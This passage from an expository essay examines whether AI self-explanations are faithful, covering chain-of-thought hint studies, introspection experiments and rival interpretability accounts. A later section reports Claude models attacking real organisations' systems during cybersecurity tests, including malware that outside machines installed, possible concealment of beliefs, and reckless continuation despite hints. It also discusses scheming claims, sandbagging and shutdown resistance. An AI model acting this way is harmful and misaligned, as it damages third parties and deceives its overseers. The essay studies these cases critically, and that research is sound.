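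The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Training shaped the routes it uses to add because they produced right answers, while it learned to explain addition by imitating what people write. The schoolbook method is a sensible hypothesis about how somebody added two numbers, and an outsider who saw only the question and the answer would probably have suggested it too.

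This is only one example, and it doesn't show that the model compared possible explanations. It may have reproduced the most familiar one, which would be abductive only in the loose sense that applies to a shopper who gives the first plausible answer.

### Hints that go unmentioned

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it might be a better guide to the model's reasons. Researchers can test this by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

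In 2025, Anthropic researchers used six types of hint to test whether models mention the hints that change their answers. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used them more often but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, using similar hints that all pointed to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases, one of the five written hints changed a model's answer to the one it suggested. Young then used another language model to judge whether the chain of thought in each of these cases acknowledged relying on the hint.

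| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data include this answer | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The overall figure was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do consistently better. The sixth hint moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, similar to Nisbett and Wilson's study, in which shoppers chose among identical stockings in different positions. This hint changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of these figures.

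DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints, almost twice as many as in Anthropic's study. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed since. The figures also depend on how acknowledgement is judged. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other language models, put the overall figure at 82.6%. For the hint giving a professor's opinion, it produced 97.3% instead of the first method's 53.9%. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing hints or models under one test than for estimating how often models conceal what influenced them.

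Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this to suggest that models suppress the acknowledgement. The models may instead have just kept their answers short, since a final answer leaves out most of the reasoning, embarrassing or not.

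*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder for arguments supporting an answer, and one of those arguments might then persuade it. That argument would be a real motivating reason, and the chain of thought would omit only what made the model look for it. But a reader would still want to know about the professor, because without the hint the model might have looked just as hard for arguments on the other side.

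### Looking for evidence of introspection

The chain-of-thought experiments compare what a model writes with what changed its answer. They do not show whether a model can detect its own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for this:

1. The report must be accurate.
2. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would lead to a different report.
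3. This dependence must be internal, so the model can't just read its own earlier text and draw a conclusion.
4. The model must represent the fact that it is in that state before or while reporting it.

The last condition excludes answers that a model gives only because stimulation makes a word likely. For example, if researchers stimulate the pattern for "love" and ask a model what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" for that reason alone. Lindsey therefore asked models whether they noticed an injected thought, a question they could not answer just by naming the concept.

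In one trial, Lindsey recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activity while it processed text in capital letters and subtracted its activity for ordinary text. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity in a different conversation. The model reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It did so before the pattern had affected its text, so it couldn't have worked this out from its own words. With the best settings, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which are now well behind the best models, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey describes failure as the norm, and warns that other details, such as the model's remark that the thought was "overly intense", may be made up.

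In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before that point, it accepted the word as intentional. So the model seems to have decided whether it had meant to write the word by checking its earlier activity, evidence that a reader of the conversation wouldn't have. The experiment also shows how such a check can fail, since Lindsey had planted the intention the model found.

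Anthropic's later research suggests which states a model can report. Researchers asked Claude to think of a sport without naming it, and the pattern for "soccer" became active. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude reported that it had been thinking of rugby. The patterns that work this way hold only a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and Claude is less able to report on the rest.

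The difference is clearest in a test with a Spanish text. Researchers replaced the model's pattern for "Spanish" with its pattern for "French". The model identified the text as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in the language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the text, it wrote in fluent Spanish. Whatever controlled the choice of words in the continuation was separate from what the model could report. If asked why it had written in a particular language, the model could therefore give a sincere-looking answer about a state that had not controlled its writing.

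*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies components that influence whether a model reports an injected state and where in the text it locates that state, which makes the reports harder to dismiss as lucky guesses. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that when models rated their own states with a number, the rating depended partly on their internal states, but the question could disturb those states. The paper recommends against using a self-report as a measurement unless researchers have shown that it reflects the state before the question.

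### Comparing a model with an outsider

Some researchers have made with language models the comparison that Nisbett and Bellows made with people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model did better, which suggests it used information that was not in the records. But Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than other models' judgements did.

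A model may also predict itself well because it resembles itself more than any outsider does. Siblings can often guess each other's choices without observing each other's thoughts. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-prediction in judgements about language. Researchers therefore have to compare the model with an outsider that closely resembles it, or show that the prediction depends on the same internal process as the behaviour.

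In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used existing interpretability methods to find out what particular features inside a model represented, how its internal activity affected its output, and which words in a prompt influenced the answer. They then trained models to describe these facts in ordinary language. With only tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of these kinds to some extent. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even a much more capable one.

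This is better evidence of special access than a fluent answer about carrying the one, because Li and colleagues compared the descriptions with measurements. But we shouldn't expect the descriptions to be more accurate than those measurements. If an interpretability method misses a second route to an answer, a model that learns from it may learn to leave that route out of its descriptions too.

### Can people use the explanation?

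We can test an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model would do if the question were slightly different. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs this test in two phases. People or language models first predict a model's answers to follow-up questions without seeing its explanation, then predict them again after seeing it. The change in accuracy measures how much the explanation helped, although the change will be small if the answers were already easy to predict.

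The results so far conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that every tested model's explanations of itself helped another model predict its answers, and that these explanations contained information an outside observer could not get. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news, but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions.

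*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether explanations from two Qwen models, one small and one large, helped five other models predict the Qwen models' behaviour. The predictors ranged from the fairly weak Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The Qwen models' ordinary explanations gave no benefit. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would have changed their behaviour, and these were often wrong. Believing them did a weak predictor little harm, but a strong one could already make better guesses from the conversation alone.

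The paper suggests that the different tasks may explain the conflict with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, whose tasks included structured records such as data about heart patients. This is plausible, because it is easier to state which entry in a record mattered than to list everything that could have changed a long conversation.

Even a large improvement in prediction would not show that a stated reason was the real one, because the false explanation about tenants would also pass most tests of prediction. Predictions are good evidence about causes when the test cases separate the stated reason from whatever usually accompanies it.

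### When a stated reason is the real one

A stated reason is the real one if the system represented that consideration and it contributed to the decision in the way described. The reason is understandable if the person asking can follow it and use it to work out what would have changed the decision. The schoolbook account of addition is understandable but false of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A complete record of the network's arithmetic would be true, but nobody could follow it. The account with two routes is both true and fairly easy to understand, but researchers had to find it because the model didn't supply it.

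Good explanations of this sort may not always exist. Some internal states don't correspond to any concept that people have a word for, and a decision may depend on many small influences, none of which would be worth mentioning alone. Even the best short explanation would then leave out much of what mattered. A model could still report that its explanation is incomplete instead of presenting the most respectable influence as the reason.

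The lending model's sentence about temporary work shows how hard it can be to check one stated reason. Changing only the job on the form would not reverse the first applicant's refusal. At a higher income, the same change would turn a refusal into an approval. This would prove that the job can affect the model's decision, but not that it did in the original case.

To settle that, researchers would have to trace whether the model's representation of the job contributed to the refusal. If it did, and the low income contributed separately, the stated reason would be real but incomplete. If the model refused because of the income before it had used the job, the stated reason would be a justification that played no part in the decision.

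The researchers could then test whether the model's explanation depends on its reasons by altering its internal activity so that only the low income led to the refusal, and asking again. A model with access to its reasons should now mention the income. If it still cited the temporary job, its first answer would have been a guess, even if it was correct. The applicant could use a correct guess, but the bank would have no grounds for trusting the model's explanation of the next refusal.

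## Rival explanations among researchers

If a model's account of itself is unreliable, researchers have to explain its behaviour themselves, usually by inference to the best explanation. But careful researchers have reached different conclusions even about very small networks that they could inspect completely.

### Two mechanisms for one task

Two rearrangements of five cards, done one after the other, have the same effect as a single rearrangement. There are 120 possible rearrangements, and researchers have trained small neural networks to take any two and output their combination.

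Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks do this by multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combination. On this account, a network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for its two inputs and multiplies them. It then gives each possible answer c this score:

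score = tr ρ(abc⁻¹)

Here c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. For the main kind of matrix they found, the score is one less than the number of cards that are back where they started after applying both rearrangements and then undoing c. All five cards return only if c is the right answer.

The evidence looked strong. Scores of this form, from just two kinds of matrix, explained 84.8% of the variance in one network's outputs. When Chughtai and colleagues discarded the rest of the output, the network's loss (a measure of its error) fell by 70%.

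Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and found no sign that it multiplied matrices, except for a one-number version that records whether a rearrangement is odd or even. They thought each neuron checks something like whether card 1 ends up in fifth place. Suppose a neuron assigns the five places the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the number for the place where the first rearrangement puts card 1, and subtracts the number for the place from which the second moves a card into fifth. The result is zero only if the two places are the same, which means card 1 ends up fifth. A positive result activates the neuron, which rules out card 1 ending up fifth, and other neurons cover the negative results. Together, the neurons rule out enough outcomes to leave one answer.

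Mathematicians call a set of rearrangements that share a feature like this a coset. Stander and colleagues pointed out that their coset account would also explain most of the earlier evidence, because a network that counts shared cosets produces scores that correlate with the traces. They also tested the account by reversing the sign of the inputs' contributions. Reversing one reduced average accuracy from 99.99% to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%, as they expected, since the two contributions could still cancel.

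Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both groups had noticed something true about individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors. In the simplest case there are five vectors, one for each card, and the network needs a neuron for each of the 25 ways to pair them. An input's contribution to a neuron follows this pattern if and only if it has both the property that Chughtai and colleagues described and the one that Stander and colleagues described. The two groups' observations were therefore compatible, and the groups disagreed about how the network used the properties they had observed.

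The new account also explained a puzzling earlier result, that networks learned one kind of matrix much more often than another of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the common kind needs 25 neurons and the rare kind needs 100.

The researchers tested their account by basing a proof on it. They used the account to build an idealised copy of a network, whose symmetry let them check every pair of inputs with a single run. They then calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from the copy's. Wherever the difference was too small to change the highest-scoring answer, this proved that the real network was right.

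Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks. It guaranteed an accuracy near 100% for about half of them and nothing for the rest. On average it took about a third of the time needed to try every input. In 45 networks they found a departure from their account, such as missing pairs of arrows, so they claim to understand only about half of the 100. The coset account gave no useful guarantee for any network. This doesn't refute it, because Wu and colleagues had to make pessimistic assumptions about details it left open.

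They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction as before. The original interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their success was weak evidence for it, because a network that worked in another way could pass the same tests.

### Many explanations for one tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked systematically for rival explanations, using networks small enough for them to list every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

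A program can compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1, or only the second. The question was whether mechanistic interpretability methods would show which algorithm the network used, and where.

Researchers can first locate a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then work out what its neurons represent. Or they can start with an algorithm that might explain the behaviour and look for neurons that match its steps. To test a match, they copy those neurons' activity from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

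Neither approach gave a unique answer. Many different circuits computed XOR perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms against the network, and each matched it perfectly in more than one place.

Researchers can give the same pattern of activity different labels. For example, if a hypothetical neuron has two binary inputs and its activity is their sum, a researcher who sets the threshold at 0.5 will label it "at least one", and a researcher who sets it at 1.5 will label it "both". Each can then look for labels for the other neurons that, together with this one, describe a working algorithm.

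The bank's two lending programs also made identical decisions by different steps, but an engineer could find out which one the bank ran by reading the code. Méloux and colleagues could not settle their question this way, because they had already looked at everything inside their network. They suggest that researchers could give up on finding a single explanation and ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change an output, but less helpful to someone who wants to know which calculation a model is performing. For that purpose, Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria and combinations of several kinds of test.

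### Scoring explanations by their virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites the conflict over the card networks as a reason to agree on criteria for choosing between explanations. It takes explanatory virtues from several philosophers and gives formulas for most of these virtues. In the formulas, E is an explanation, x is the data researchers had when they proposed it, x₁ to xₙ are the separate items in x, and y is the data they collect afterwards.

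*Accuracy* is how probable the explanation makes the known data:

accuracy = P(x | E)

*Co-explanation* is how much better it accounts for the data together than one item at a time:

co-explanation = log [P(x | E) ÷ (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

For example, OpenAI's models started to mention both goblins and gremlins. Suppose that, if training rewarded a nerdy style, each change had a probability of 0.5 and both together had a probability of 0.4. If the changes were independent given this explanation, the probability of both would be 0.25 and co-explanation would be zero. Here, co-explanation is the natural logarithm of 0.4 ÷ 0.25, or about 0.47.

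*Fruitfulness* is the same as accuracy but for later data, so researchers can't achieve it by fitting the explanation to what they already know:

fruitfulness = P(y | E)

Researchers can measure an explanation's *simplicity* by counting the things it assumes, measuring the length of its description in bits, or finding the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Lower is better on all three measures, but they can rank the same explanations differently.

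An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small change to it would increase this quantity, where k(E) is a measure of its complexity:

log P(x | E) − k(E)

Suppose somebody adds an exception to cover an awkward case, and this doubles the probability of the data. The first term then rises by 1 (using logarithms to base 2). If the exception takes ten bits to state, the total falls by 9, so the exception is not worth adding. This is close to Bayesian reasoning, because if every extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, the total is the logarithm of the product of the prior and the likelihood.

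Ayonrinde and Jaburi then assess four methods.

| Method | What it does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Sorts inputs or internal activity into groups of similar cases | Easy to test and to simplify, but describes no causal mechanism |
| Sparse autoencoders | Break internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once | Researchers check accuracy and simplicity, but can keep adding features, so the explanations may be easy to vary |
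| Circuit analysis | Finds the part of a network that performs a task | Testable by intervention, but treats each task separately and offers few general principles |
| Compact proofs | Turn an explanation into a guarantee about performance, as Wu and colleagues did | Reward both accuracy and simplicity, but nobody yet knows how to use them on much larger models |

They consider compact proofs the most promising of the four. Jaburi was also among the researchers who used compact proofs on the card networks, so the endorsement is not independent, but the proofs did expose gaps that interventions had missed in an explanation.

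The virtues only partly solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found. XOR has just four possible inputs, and the rival circuits give the correct output for all of them, so accuracy can't separate them. Simplicity would eliminate the larger circuits but could leave a tie between two small ones, or between two places in the network where the same algorithm fits. Being hard to vary doesn't break the tie either, because it compares an explanation only with slight variations of it, so two very different explanations can both pass.

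Simplicity can also mislead. Of the 100 card networks, 45 departed from the pattern, so the simplest account, that they all work alike, is false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the virtues are reliable signs of truth, but philosophers dispute this, and training need not produce the mechanism that is easiest to describe. Co-explanation and fruitfulness were more useful to Wu and colleagues, whose account explained why networks tend to use one kind of matrix, which neither earlier account had done.

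### Why Claude models attacked real systems

Researchers who study behaviour from outside face the same problem, though the explanations they compare are often motives rather than mechanisms. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was told to find a secret in a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the three incidents found by then. The company thought at the time that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In September it revised this explanation and said it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

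The models might have made an honest mistake, recklessly pursued the task even though it could do real harm, or concealed what they knew. These explanations lead to different predictions, shown here with the results for Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried Anthropic most.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Better evidence that the systems are real will stop the model | Hints did not stop it, but a plain statement mostly did |
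| Recklessness | The model will continue even when it admits that it may do harm | It often did |
| Concealment | What the model says will depend on who may read it, or conflict with its internal activity | There were weak signs of both |

Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. In its chain of thought, the model identified only 1% of the results it received as signs of the real internet. When Anthropic showed the same results one at a time to fresh copies of the model, they judged that 79% came from real systems. Anthropic takes this as evidence of biased reasoning. But some of the difference may be reasonable, because the fresh copies had not received the instruction that there was no internet access.

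A better test was to replay the incident with altered evidence. Anthropic started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added hints that the internet was real. The model then said this might be so in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, the same as without the hints. This is hard to explain as an honest mistake. But the model's beliefs did make some difference. When a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued by the same route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

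Anthropic also inserted a reminder to leave outside systems alone. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it received, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. It seems to have continued partly because it had already started.

The explanation that fits Mythos 5 doesn't fit the other models equally well. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later recognised a real company and stopped. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. This fell to 0% when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and rose to 100% when the model's reasoning began with a statement that the company was real. A mistaken belief explains more in this case, though the model reached it by interpreting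 the evidence in a biased way.

Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Evidence that the company was real hardly changed the model's behaviour, because the model already accepted this. It acted against the company in about 69% of unaltered replays, in 23% of replays with a notice that access was not permitted, and in none where the instructions clearly prohibited it. The model was mistaken about having permission, but it was also reckless, since it almost never asked whether it had permission.

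The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly tried to abandon its task, but a fault in the test prevented it. The research model also gave up readily when Anthropic offered it a way to. These two attacks may therefore have happened partly because the tests gave the models no way to stop.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide any of the actions. It is less clear whether Mythos 5 misreported its beliefs. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that nobody running the test would read them, compared with 13% otherwise. In 19% of the steps where it called its surroundings simulated, the output of a tool that translates internal activity into words described those surroundings as real. But such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats these results as only weakly suggestive.

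The replays are also limited because they began from transcripts in which the model had often already behaved badly, and because language models graded the results. When Anthropic built new simulated tests, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly said that some or all of its surroundings were fake. Such tests can therefore show which models are more dangerous, but not how a model would behave if it mistook real surroundings for fake ones. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, is conducting its own investigation.

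Anthropic also looked for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. But it had trained Mythos 5 without some tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't succeed. It took a version from midway through training and trained it further with more of these tasks. On a scale from 1 (least biased) to 10 (most biased), the resulting model averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. This helps to explain why Mythos 5 rather than another model behaved so badly, which is a different question from what led it to act at each step.

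### The warning from ape language research

Striking behaviour has misled researchers before. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Many people took this as evidence that she could combine words to describe something new.

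The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to show the same with a chimpanzee called Nim. But when he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting them. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a string of repeated requests for an orange. The duller hypothesis that Nim made signs until he got what he wanted would explain this as well as language does.

Summerfield and colleagues think that many claims about scheming have similar faults. In one popular story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely claimed to be blind to get past a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell the story usually leave out that a researcher suggested the website and operated it for the model. In another study, models gave wrong answers when instructed to, and its researchers presented this as a warning that models may hide their abilities. Without a suitable comparison,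 the result shows only that models tend to follow instructions.

The scenario can also make ordinary behaviour sound sinister. A model told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down may sometimes keep going. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving it equally contradictory instructions about choosing between two desserts. If its responses are inconsistent there too, confusion rather than a wish to survive may explain the first result.

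One objection they anticipate is that a single example is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. They reply that researchers have to know whether the behaviour recurs, since a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or may have misjudged it. This is a good reply to claims about motives but a weaker one to claims about capability, because one well-documented success does show that a model can do something, as long as nobody helped it.

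A second objection is that researchers should accept weak evidence because the stakes are so high. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the importance of a conclusion shouldn't affect how researchers assess the evidence for it. A 5% chance of disaster can still justify precautions without anyone pretending that the chance is 50%. A third objection is that chains of thought show models planning to scheme. Summerfield and colleagues agree that this is suggestive, but warn against taking such reasoning literally. They also concede that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, since AI systems are improving fast and chimpanzees were not. Some early reports may therefore be worth publishing before researchers have run every control.

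Anthropic's September assessment avoids some of these faults. It reports how often each behaviour occurred, and many of its replays include a comparison. But it began with very few incidents, and Summerfield and colleagues' more mundane hypothesis is still worth considering. The instructions told the models to attack a target but didn't say which systems were off limits, so some of what looks like recklessness may have been obedience to incomplete instructions. This explanation fits Opus 4.7's response to a clear prohibition well, but it fits Mythos 5 less well because a reminder of the limits lost much of its effect within three turns.

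### Finding where the rivals disagree

The most useful experiment is one for which the rival explanations predict different results. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 45% of replays. If it is making an honest mistake, hints that the situation is real should reduce that rate to 10%. If it is reckless, the rate should stay at 45%. If the model still acts harmfully in 9 of 20 independent replays with the hints, that result is about 3,400 times as probable under recklessness as under an honest mistake. When two explanations predict the same result, the ratio is 1, and running more replays won't help distinguish them.

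A ratio of 3,400 compares only the explanations on the list. A model that hadn't noticed the hints would also continue 45% of the time, so researchers have to check that an intervention changed what they meant it to change. Anthropic could largely rule out that Mythos 5 had missed the hints, because they made the model much more likely to say that the internet might be real. The list should also include dull explanations, such as following instructions, making an error or responding to a researcher's hint.

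Researchers can't always find an experiment that separates rival explanations. Two algorithms may predict the same result for every change they can make to a small network, or the incident they want to explain may have happened only once. Researchers can then accept only what the remaining explanations have in common, as with the rival theories about the origin of life. Méloux and colleagues' network certainly computes XOR, whichever algorithm it uses. Without deciding what Mythos 5 believed, Anthropic could be confident that hints alone would not reliably stop it.
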